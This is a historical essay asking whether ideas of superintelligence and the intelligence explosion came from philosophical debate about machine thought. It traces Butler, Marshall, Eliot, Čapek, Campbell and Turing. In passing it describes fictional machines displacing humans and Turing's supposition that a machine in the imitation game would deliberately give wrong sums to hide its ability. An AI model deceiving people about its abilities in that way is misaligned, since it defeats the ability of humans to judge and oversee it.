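# Did the ideas of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion come from philosophical thinking about machine thought?

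## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in a 1965 paper that he expected one. Both ideas were once marginal but are now commonly debated. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco as centring on whether such an explosion is near.

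In the years when these ideas took shape, philosophers, mathematicians and brain scientists were arguing about a different question, whether a machine can think at all. The best-known text of that debate is a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed to replace the question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Asking what would happen if machines thought better than people is a logical next step, and Turing and Good had been wartime colleagues. But it takes some preparation to find out whether one line of thought actually grew out of the other.

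### Superintelligence, self-improvement, explosion, singularity

Writers often use "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" as if they meant the same thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the first term famous, has defined it in at least two ways. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) quotes one definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes his 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions specify how well the intellect performs, but not what it consists of or how it came about. It need not be a computer program written from scratch. Bostrom's possible routes, as listed in *Humanity in the Age of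 AI* (2025), include biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces and whole-brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain into software.

In recursive self-improvement, a machine improves itself or designs a better successor, which then does the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly, including cases in which people still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains only speed up progress by some multiple or soon taper off. An explosion is one possible result of the process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes much the same distinction, saying that the process becomes an explosion only if the rounds are fast enough and the gains do not quickly level off.

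A small sum shows why "each machine builds a better one" is not enough. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points over its maker, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than the last, forever, and the total gain never reaches 20. Ord works with a more general model, common in the recent literature, in which A stands for the capability of the AI system and its rate of growth depends on A itself:

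dA/dt = kAʳ

In the model, the growth of capability (A) depends on the exponent r. If r is 0, growth is linear, and if r is 1, it is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A passes every finite level before some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord does not think anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the model would stop fitting at some earlier point. He also finds a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and a singularity. If the rate of growth is A log(A), capability outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date, so there can be an explosion without a mathematical singularity.

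The futurist's term "technological singularity" is even looser. It refers to a supposed point beyond which technical change is too fast or too strange to foresee. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict the future of AI, cites a survey that found nine overlapping theories of the singularity, some of which don't involve a thinking machine. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". As Fisher and Severini quote it, that sentence is about technology in general. They identify the American historian Henry Adams as a forerunner, who in 1904 reasoned from the doubling rate of coal extraction.

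Some reference works don't clearly separate the singularity from the intelligence explosion. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the concept to Good's 1965 paper, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also credits him with formulating the singularity first. These claims can be right only if "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, because Ulam had published von Neumann's remark about a singularity in 1958.

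Superintelligence could also arise without an intelligence explosion. Engineers might build a machine that outdoes people at everything and set it to work on chemistry, without ever planning a successor. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes a slow path of this kind, which ends in superintelligent but fairly stable machines that go through no exponential cycles of self-improvement. Conversely, a program can improve itself without becoming superintelligent. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned without human games by playing itself millions of times. Within days it beat the earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. *Scientific American* uses it to make Good's explosion seem less far-fetched, but it is at least as good an example of self-improvement without an explosion, because it got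 better only at Go and never redesigned the learning procedure its engineers had given it.

The ideas could therefore have separate origins. Tracing the singularity to coal statistics, for example, would not show where the idea of the intelligence explosion came from.

### Philosophers on machine minds before the computer

The debate on machine thought is the philosophical argument over whether a machine, especially a digital computer, can think, understand or have a mind. It includes proposed criteria for thought, as well as objections and replies, but not stories about thinking robots, the engineering of computers or the fear that machines will take over. The boundaries are blurry because one person could combine two or three of these in a single lecture, as Turing did.

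The argument is much older than the computer. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people and gave two ways to tell them from real people. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said. It might also do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps time better than we do, but it would fail at others, because it depends on the particular arrangement of its parts, while reason can be used in any situation. So Descartes already distinguished a machine that beats people at one task from a mind that can turn to anything, and he thought machines would never have such a mind.

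Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz built a calculating machine and hoped for a symbolic language so exact that people could settle disputes by calculation. On this view, a mechanism could carry out reasoning, or a good part of it. But in the *Monadology* of 1714, he asked the reader to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking inside, he wrote, would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. The two views are compatible, since a machine may reason correctly and still perceive nothing. This possibility came up again in the twentieth century, when people began to ask whether a computer's right answers were evidence of a mind.

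Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, rejected the exception Descartes had made for human beings. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he treated thought as a property of suitably organised matter and guessed that a patient teacher might train an ape to speak. If people are machines that think, then the claim that no machine can think is false. A century later Ada Lovelace, writing about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, saw that such an engine could work on things other than numbers. Her example, according to an essay in MIT Technology Review, was composing music, though she denied that the engine could originate anything.

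These authors gave the later debate a test by conversation, a worry about inner experience, a materialist reply and a doubt about originality, but none of these passages describes a machine that builds a better machine.

### The stored-program computer

Several later arguments depend on the stored-program computer, which was developed in the 1940s. Earlier electronic calculators held their numbers in electronic circuits but got their instructions from punched tape or from cables and switches set by hand. Operators could spend days replugging ENIAC, a large American machine of 1945, to give it a new problem. A stored-program computer holds its instructions as numbers, in the same memory as the numbers it works on. Von Neumann set out the design in a 1945 report, Turing wrote a detailed proposal of his own soon afterwards, and a small machine in Manchester ran the first stored program in June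 1948.

A program can therefore alter itself. Suppose a program has to add up a hundred numbers stored in memory locations 100 to 199. One of its instructions is "add the number in location 100". The machine stores that instruction as a number, so the program can add 1 to it, which changes it to "add the number in location 101". By repeating this step, the program can add all the numbers with a handful of instructions instead of a hundred. Programmers of the period routinely used this trick.

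This is not intelligent, because the programmer foresaw every change. Still, a machine that can rewrite one instruction can in principle rewrite any of them, so its maker no longer fixes its behaviour permanently. If the program could also tell which changes were improvements, it could improve itself. Giving it that ability is nearly all of the difficulty, but this is now a problem of method, not of what the hardware allows.

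The idea of the stored program came from engineers and from mathematical logic, not from the debate on whether machines think. The main source in logic was Turing's 1936 paper, which imagined a universal machine that reads a description of any other computing machine and does what that machine would do. People on both sides of the debate later appealed to the idea. An author who reasons from self-altering programs to self-improving machines may therefore be relying on philosophers, or only on the same hardware the philosophers were discussing.

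### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that the ideas of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion would not have arisen as they did without the debate on machine thought. The weak form is that the debate was one of several sources of these ideas.

The weak claim would be true if a single influential author had borrowed a single premise. The strong claim is harder to test because nobody can observe a twentieth century without Turing's paper. It becomes less plausible if somebody reached the same idea before the debate began or without knowing about it, or if an author's argument still works without anything he took from the debate. It becomes more plausible if the argument fails without the borrowed part. The words "as they did" can also make the strong claim empty, since a defender can always say that the ideas would otherwise have come a little later or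 in different language. To give the claim content, its defender has to name what would have been missing.

### How existing histories tell the story

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone write about AI existential safety, the effort to stop AI from threatening humanity's survival. They mention *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler and Isaac Asimov as signs of an old fear, but their section on early ideas opens with Turing in 1950 and moves on to Good, who they say was the first to posit an intelligence explosion. They do not argue that Turing's ideas led to Good's, though readers will probably infer it from the order. The passages they take from Turing are his admission that he has no very convincing positive arguments and his defence of conjecture as a help to research, and they do not suggest that Good used either.

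*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) wrote while running an AI-safety institute, starts with Butler in 1863 and ends in 1993. It includes Karel Čapek's robots, von Neumann and Turing. Muehlhauser finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a paper that Good wrote in 1959, six years before the one that Burden et al. credit. He thinks the ideas grew and changed over decades "as they passed from mind to mind", rather than coming from a few great men.

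Muehlhauser's timeline is not evidence against the philosophers' influence, because he deliberately left out work concerned only with whether AI is possible, and gave Turing's 1950 paper as an example. The timeline also cannot establish that the ideas were "passed from mind to mind", because a list of dates does not show whether one person got an idea from another. In the discussion below the post, Muehlhauser defended the timeline partly by saying it could help predict how often people arrive at ideas like the intelligence explosion independently, rather than learning them from others.

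James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest of the recent accounts to the strong claim. He traces the idea to a combination of Cold War strategy and computational theory in the 1950s. He argues that Turing's test, by judging intelligence on observable behaviour, made it something people could measure and rank, and machines could eventually outdo. This identifies what would have been missing without the test, but it is not obviously right. Psychologists had been measuring and ranking intelligence since Alfred Binet's test of 1905, and the highest result in Turing's game is passing for a person. O'Sullivan also reports Ulam's recollection as if von Neumann had spoken of machines that improve their own design. The words that Fisher and Severini quote contain no reference to such machines, which is a good reason to prefer an author's own text to anyone's summary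 of it.

Other writers give philosophers little or no role in the origin of these ideas. Fisher and Severini trace a line of people who extrapolated growth curves, from Adams on coal to the inventor Ray Kurzweil on microchips. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) places the "true origin" of the warning about extinction in a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, begin with Darwin, whose theory some writers applied to machines almost as soon as he published it. Playboy's *Machina Ex Deux* (1961), published four years before Good's famous paper, already called the threat from man's own creations a tired cliché and traced it back through Čapek, Butler and Mary Shelley to Faust and Daedalus.

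Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because evolving machines, accelerating growth, the fear of machine takeover and the intelligence explosion are different subjects. But when two accounts give different origins for the same idea, listing precursors or pointing out similarities between ideas cannot show which account is right.

### Contact, dependence and other sources

Three tests do better, if one applies them author by author.

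The first test is contact, meaning whether documents show that the author knew the debate on machine thought. A citation, a letter, or a record that he attended a discussion of it would be enough. Contact is easier to prove than to rule out, because conversations often go unrecorded.

The second is dependence, meaning that the author's argument needs a premise, definition or reply that came from the debate. We can check this by removing that piece and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

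The third is what other sources the author named or demonstrably used, which might include fiction, evolution, statistics or engineering. Good himself points to fiction. In his often-quoted passage, which jefftk (2026) reproduces in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he finds it curious that people so seldom make his point outside science fiction.

In an invented example, a philosopher named Marsh publishes an essay in 1950 arguing that a machine could think, and adds at the end that such a machine might one day surpass us. In 1960 an engineer named Holt publishes a paper arguing that machines will design better machines and leave us behind. Because Marsh came first and the two conclusions sound alike, a historian might hastily conclude that Holt developed Marsh's idea. The tests are meant to prevent this kind of hasty conclusion.

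Suppose Holt's notebooks survive and list what he read, but Marsh is not in them, and both authors turn out to have grown up reading the same magazine story about a self-building robot. The story then explains the similarity between their ideas, and Marsh's essay played no part. Or suppose Holt did read Marsh and cites her on his first page, but his argument starts from the fact that machine tools already make machine tools. Every step would still hold without the citation, so he knew her work but his argument doesn't depend on it. His argument needs hers only if he has to answer the objection that designing takes thought, which no machine has, and he uses her reply to do so.

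Fisher and Severini draw the same distinction in a real case. They report that the writer Megan O'Gieblyn found strong "resonances" between believers in the singularity and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and they list a direct historical link separately, as only a possibility.

Dependence will be the hardest of the three to judge. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at design, whether or not they understand what they are doing or are conscious, so the debate about machine minds can seem irrelevant to Good's argument. But a critic could answer that the argument rests on a decision to ask how well machines do the work, which is what Turing had argued for in 1950. Whether Good needed Turing for this, or would have taken it for granted as any statistician or engineer might, depends on what Good wrote and read.

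## Samuel Butler and machine fiction before the computer

Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture on intelligent machines, and Good pointed to science fiction, so both men knew of older writing about machines that outdo people. Readers easily confuse three ideas in that writing: machines will surpass us, they will replace us as masters of the Earth, and they will improve machines, each designing a better successor. Only the third is recursive self-improvement. Any of the three can occur without the others; for example, a machine could outthink everybody and remain a servant, or push people aside without being clever.

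### Darwin's theory applied to machines

Butler was a Cambridge graduate who sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep instead of entering the Church. He read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In December 1862 he published a dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in which one speaker explains natural selection using the settlers' cats as an example. The cats multiply until food runs short, the weaker ones die, and the survivors pass on whatever slight advantage saved them. Darwin came across a copy and sent it to a magazine editor, hoping for a reprint and praising its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. His note appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of the New Zealand articles.

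Six months later Butler applied the theory to machines in a letter to the same newspaper, signed "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, starts with the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, which Butler treats as the primitive organisms of a "mechanical kingdom". He then turns to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and says that machines had developed this far while plants and animals hardly changed.

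Butler writes that machines evolve because people keep and copy the ones that serve them well and drop the rest. This selects among machines as competition for food and safety does in nature. The watch, for example, is a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thinks it may one day make clocks extinct.

He then asks what creature will follow man as ruler of the Earth, and answers that we are building it ourselves. Engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for them what intellect has done for us. The governor of a steam engine is a simple example. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine without anyone touching it. Butler expects such powers to accumulate "in the course of ages" until people are the inferior race, in power and in self-control.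 He thinks the machines will then keep us as we keep horses and dogs, and will treat us well because they need us to feed them, mend them and produce their young.

He contradicts himself on that last point, first saying that humans will always control the breeding of machines, then allowing a few lines later that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would profit from it. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, adding that if this is impossible, we are already slaves.

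In this argument, people lose control by coming to depend on machines. Each improvement benefits whoever makes it, and nobody has to want the final result. Butler describes his future machines as having perpetually calm minds, but he never argues that a machine could have a mind. His argument would also work if the machines were mindless, as long as they regulated themselves and people could not live without them.

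### Butler's case for conscious machines

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator, a traveller in an unknown country, translates *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that had persuaded the inhabitants to destroy their machinery. In its opening chapter, Butler argues that machines could become conscious, which he had not done in the letter.

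The treatise describes the early Earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have said that nothing conscious could come out of it, and he would have been wrong. Machines have little consciousness now, as molluscs do, but by the same reasoning this does not tell us much about how conscious machines will be later.

He then challenges the distinction between conscious and mechanical behaviour. His examples are a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. He anticipates the objection that only light and heat are at work in the potato, and replies by asking whether every human sensation isn't chemical and mechanical too.

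This leads to a dilemma. Either some apparently mechanical behaviour is slightly conscious, in which case the better machines may already have the germs of consciousness, or plants and minerals have no consciousness at all. In the second case, if evolution is true, conscious people descend from unconscious things, so conscious machines might descend from unconscious ones. They might even become "more than conscious". He doesn't try to describe that state, because nothing in human experience would help us imagine it.

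The second half of the dilemma removes one reason for calling conscious machines impossible, but it does not make them likely. Most lines of descent never led to anything like a human mind, and the writer would still have to explain why selecting machines for usefulness should produce consciousness.

In the next two chapters of *Erewhon*, Butler has the writer take up several objections. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce, the writer answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, so people may be to machines what the bee is to clover. He adds that it does not matter that no steam engine ever made a whole steam engine, because an engine is more like a city than an animal, and special machines breed each of its parts.

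The writer also answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own, while its driver can stop whenever he pleases. The writer replies that the driver chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line, and that he works for food and warmth much as the engine works for coal and water. The driver is conscious of his wants and the engine apparently isn't, but the writer considers this difference temporary.

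He also concedes that machines, though superhumanly strong and accurate at their own tasks, do badly when something unexpected happens. Descartes had used this narrowness to distinguish machines from reason, which can be applied to anything. Butler, who does not name Descartes here, treats it as a difference of degree. He argues that oysters and people are each prepared for the emergencies they usually meet, and that every day engineers extend the range of emergencies machines can handle.

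### A satirist who argued like a philosopher

Reviewers took these chapters as a joke against Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, Butler denied this and professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. But he also called the treatise an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that it was aimed at another book, which he would not name.

He had also published the opposite view in an 1865 article, "Lucubratio Ebria", which called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and expect their triumph. Machines, he wrote, are extra limbs that people add to their own bodies. He called an umbrella an organ for keeping off rain, and a train a foot that five hundred people can own at once. In *Erewhon*, a second writer makes this argument against the first and loses. Yet in 1901 Butler recalled that the idea of machines as limbs had led him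 to a later book on heredity and habit, whose theory he believed "quite sound".

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that scholars disagree about whether Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin. It also treats the quotations from *Erewhon* as Butler's own thinking because he developed them from his earlier essays. This is hard to accept, since he also developed the rival view from an earlier essay.

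Butler was a satirist, though probably not of Darwin, and he used real philosophical arguments. The publisher's reader who turned the novel down described it as a philosophical work with little chance of wide popularity. The treatise has criteria, objections and replies, so it belongs to the debate on machine thought in the sense used here, some eighty years before Turing's paper. The soundness of Butler's dilemma doesn't depend on whether he believed it, and a later reader could take it more seriously than he did.

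But in 1863 Butler had already written of machines ruling the world, without arguing that they could be conscious. He added that argument later, so the idea did not come from it.

### Who improves the machines?

In *Erewhon*, people design the better machines by inventing, comparing and discarding, while the machines only manufacture. Butler writes that man spends enormous labour and thought "in making machines breed always better and better", and that the improvements may accumulate without limit. He calls the speed of mechanical progress the most alarming thing about it, but he means that it is fast by biological standards. When the writer of the treatise asks how much better machines may become at breeding machines, he allows them twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand.

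Butler comes closest to describing a feedback loop in the reply to the treatise, where the second writer describes civilisation and mechanical progress as "each developing and being developed by the other". A stick extends the body's reach, the mind grows with the body's new powers, and a better mind invents better tools. Ord's broad use of "recursive self-improvement" might cover this loop, since it includes cases in which people do nearly all the work, but the narrower meaning of a machine that designs its successor does not.

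Other Victorians wrote about machines that multiply. In 1844 the novelist and politician Benjamin Disraeli called the sight of "machines making machines" in Manchester the mystery of mysteries. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes a paper called "Ye Machine", which Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read to a Cambridge discussion society in about 1867. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind he could explain mechanically, so he imagined a machine that learns. Whenever two of its wheels turn together, it links them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band until turning one wheel reliably turns the other. Such a machine might make others like itself with small variations, and natural selection would then favour the better ones. He thought a very powerful one might discover laws that people had not yet found.

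Marshall's paper makes it hard to leave philosophy out of the history of these ideas. He started from a question about the nature of mind and arrived, in one paper, at a machine that outdoes human scientists, which is the route that the claim about philosophical origins supposes. But only a small circle heard the paper, and it was first published only in 1994, by the scholar Tiziano Raffaelli, so it is very unlikely that Good or his contemporaries got anything from it.

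George Eliot expressed a similar fear in her last book, published in 1879. In one chapter, the narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and replace mankind without ever being conscious. Butler thought she had taken the idea from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds it just as possible that she reached it independently, since she knew Darwin and the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing on whether animals are machines. Her vision rests on a philosophical premise from Victorian arguments about animals and consciousness, that a thing can do everything a mind does without feeling anything.

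None of these writers describes machines that design machines better than themselves. In 1891 Wilford Hall, an American defender of divine creation, considered a similar idea and rejected it, writing that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself.

### Robots that cannot make robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and the play gave English the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers mass-produced in a factory. The manager, Domin, explains that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy, just as a petrol engine needs no tassels. The robots later rise up and kill every human but one.

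The robots in *R.U.R.* replace humans, but they do not improve themselves. After the massacre they cannot even copy themselves, because the formula people used to make them has burned, and they beg the last man to rediscover it.

### John W. Campbell's chain of machines

In August 1932 the American magazine *Amazing Stories* published *The Last Evolution* by John W. Campbell, who was 22 and later became an influential science-fiction editor. The story (Campbell, 1932) is set in 2538, when machines think and work independently and two million people live off what the machines produce, mostly in idleness. Machines reason without error but slowly, step by step, while people leap to conclusions without knowing how they got there. Then aliens arrive with a ray that destroys all life but leaves machines unharmed.

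With a second alien fleet several days away, nearly all the science-machines work together, under the direction of another machine, to build a new kind of brain with a different mechanism of thought. They fill it with everything that people and machines have learned in six centuries. The work takes a day, and they call the result F-1.

F-1 asks a human scientist, Roal, what he is thinking about, and gets a vague idea about the hydrogen atom. F-1 uses this idea to work out how to release all the energy in matter, which people had failed to do for centuries. It then uses the discovery to build a smaller machine, F-2, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 has an electronic memory with unlimited capacity, whereas F-1's memory was atomic. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and takes it apart.

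The aliens kill everyone except Roal and his colleague Trest. Roal predicts that the last stage of evolution will be a machine of pure force, and F-2 sets out to make one. Its first attempt, a ball of white light, tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and tries to destroy it. F-2 destroys the ball and tries again. The second being is friendly, doubles in size within moments, and sends the aliens home after telling them that they cannot comprehend its intelligence.

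In Campbell's story, machines design F-1, F-1 designs F-2, and F-2 designs an intelligence far above its own. Each is better than its maker, and the whole chain takes days. This is recursive self-improvement by the definition used here, in a story sold at American news-stands in 1932. The final being is a superintelligence, though Campbell didn't use the word.

The blog review Variety SF's *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)* (2009) likewise describes machines that build better versions of themselves. But it places that ability before the invasion, whereas in Campbell's text the machines begin improving themselves only when they need to win a war. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, omits the story's most original idea, mentioning the story only as a cross-reference under Butler's warning that machines will replace us.

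Campbell's process differs slightly from the one Good later described. Human intuition starts two of the steps, since F-1 needs Roal's thought about hydrogen and F-2 needs his hint about pure force. The chain also stops with the force-beings. There are millions of them more than a hundred thousand years later, but Campbell mentions no successor, and his title suggests that none will come.

| Work | Machines surpass us | Machines replace us | Machines improve machines |
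|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 letter | In power and self-control | Yes, and keep us as domestic animals | No, people improve them |
| Butler, *Erewhon* | In power, perhaps in consciousness | Yes, unless people destroy them first | No, people improve them |
| Marshall, c. 1867 | In scientific discovery | No | By natural selection, not design |
| Eliot, 1879 | In all skilled work | Yes, without being conscious | No, they repair and reproduce themselves |
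| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | As workers | Yes, by killing us | No |
| Campbell, 1932 | In every field by the end | Yes, after aliens kill us | Yes, three times in a row |

### Evolution, engines and the strong claim

Butler and Campbell wrote before the debate of the 1940s and 1950s, so they could not have taken anything from it, though they could have drawn on older philosophy of mind. Butler clearly knew the kind of objection that philosophers raised against thinking machines, since he answers several in *Erewhon*. But he names no philosopher of machine minds as a source, and his 1863 argument works without answering those objections. The question of whether machines can think does not come up in Campbell's story, where they think on the first page and nobody doubts it.

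Butler and Campbell both used the theory of evolution. Butler acknowledged Darwin's influence in his letters and prefaces, and he used the steam engine as his evidence. In Campbell's story, Roal explains that machines have an evolutionary advantage because they can change overnight, while living things need thousands of years. Campbell also drew on atomic physics, the source of the discovery that lets F-1 build something better than itself.

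This is a serious problem for the strong claim, because Campbell showed no interest in whether machines can think, yet he published the central idea in 1932, eighteen years before Turing's paper on the imitation game. It does not follow that Good learned the idea from Campbell. A defender of the strong claim can also point out that Campbell imagined only one chain of machines in one emergency, and gave no general reason to expect that a machine cleverer than its makers would also be better than they are at building the next one.

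## Alan Turing, 1947 to 1951

Campbell's readers had to take it on trust that machines could think, but Alan Turing had to give reasons because he was designing a real computer. After the war he joined the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he planned a stored-program computer called the ACE (Automatic Computing Engine), and in 1948 he moved to Manchester University. Between 1947 and 1951 he wrote five texts about intelligent machines, which the philosopher Jack Copeland collected in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Turing mentions in all five that machines might take people's place, but at first he is joking about jobs, and he doesn't write that we should expect machines to take control until 1951.

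### Masters and servants

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it punched cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over both jobs. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants, and the masters were at risk too, because as soon as any part of programming becomes routine, somebody can write a program to do it. Turing suspected that the masters would protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

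He then remarked that this topic led naturally to the question of how far a computer could imitate human activities. In 1947 Turing started from replacement, which he reached by considering the daily work of programmers, and moved from there to the question about thinking. One would expect the opposite order if the idea of machines overtaking us came out of the debate on machine thought.

Turing next addressed the complaint that computers can only carry out the processes people give them. He asked his audience to imagine a machine that could alter its own instructions. After a while it might have changed them beyond recognition and still be doing useful calculations, perhaps the ones its makers wanted, but much more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. At that point, he thought, we would have to call the machine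 intelligent.

Turing was describing a machine that improves itself, but he did not expect it to get far alone. At the end of the lecture he warned against expecting a machine to build up many of its own instructions, since no person adds very much to human knowledge either. He said the machine would need contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards.

### An unwelcome rival

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory, in the summer of 1948, but it went unpublished for twenty years. He opens with five reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first is that they do not want mankind to have rivals in intellectual power. He says intellectuals feel this as much as anyone and have more to lose. He compares the prospect to another animal species superseding us, which he considers almost as disagreeable and indisputably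 possible in theory.

Turing mentions the possibility of a superior machine here only to explain why people refuse to believe in one. He calls their objection purely emotional and sees no need to refute it. That is a fair reply, because an outcome can be both unpleasant and possible. But he had noticed the possibility by 1948 and put it aside without asking how it might come about.

Two other ideas in the report matter for what he wrote later. The first is that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. Suppose we want a program that calculates some function to a given accuracy within a given time. Every program corresponds to a whole number, so the task is to find a number with the right property. Trying the numbers in order is hopeless, since the right one would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a machine would need a better method, such as searching through proofs. A machine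 that was good at this would be writing programs, and it could in principle look for a better version of its own, though Turing does not mention that possibility.

He also describes what he calls a "cultural search". He writes that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. People spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of others, and may then make a very few discoveries and pass them on. He therefore sees the search as carried out by the whole community rather than by individuals.

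### The imitation game

At the end of the 1948 report, Turing describes an experiment with chess. One person chooses moves by following written rules, an arrangement Turing calls a "paper machine". A rather poor player in another room plays against either this machine or another poor player, and has to tell which. Turing had tried a similar experiment and thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell.

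In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, Turing replaced the chess with conversation. The imitation game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and sends them typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He replaces the question "Can machines think?" with this one, dismissing the original as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

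The change limits the evidence to the machine's answers, though anyone who asks whether a machine really thinks may also want to know what goes on inside it and whether it feels anything. Turing defended this limit by arguing that if we could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, we could be sure another person thinks only by being that person. In practice we accept the polite convention that everyone thinks, and an examiner decides from a candidate's answers whether he has understood a subject or learnt it by rote. Turing wanted machines to be judged the same way. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before judging machines by their answers.

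Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, and Copeland rightly insists that it is not a definition. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail because its thinking is too unlike ours. Turing called this objection very strong, but he answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does pass. Passing would therefore be good evidence of thought, though failing would show little. His forecast was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

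The game is a poor measure of superintelligence, because a machine much better than people would have to hide its ability. In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The machine waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine would make such mistakes deliberately, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

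Turing's decision to judge machines by their work carries over to superintelligence, because we can check whether a machine's proofs or designs are better than any person's.

Turing also mentioned machines cleverer than people in his reply to a mathematical objection. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing's own 1936 work implied that every question-answering computer must get some question wrong or never answer it. Critics concluded that the human mind is superior. Turing answered that people often get questions wrong too, and that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has not shown superiority over all machines. He wrote that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but "there might be other machines cleverer again, and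 so on", without saying who would build them.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing discussed the fear of losing our superiority under its own heading, the "Heads in the Sand" objection. People who raise it hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful. Turing thought they needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

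### Lady Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything, but could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Later writers sharpened this into the objection that a machine does only what people tell it to do. The objection is a problem for any argument that machines will overtake us. If a machine could do only what its makers already knew how to do, it might work faster than they do, but it could not discover anything beyond them.

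Turing replied that Lovelace was describing the evidence she had. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns, whether or not she or Babbage realised it. He also doubted that human originality is so different, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not come from something they were taught.

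Another version of the objection is that machines never surprise us. Turing replied that they surprised him all the time. He thought philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict the next result by studying earlier ones. He used the example against a different objection, about whether human behaviour follows rules, but it applies here too, because people who understand every instruction in a program may still have no idea what it will do.

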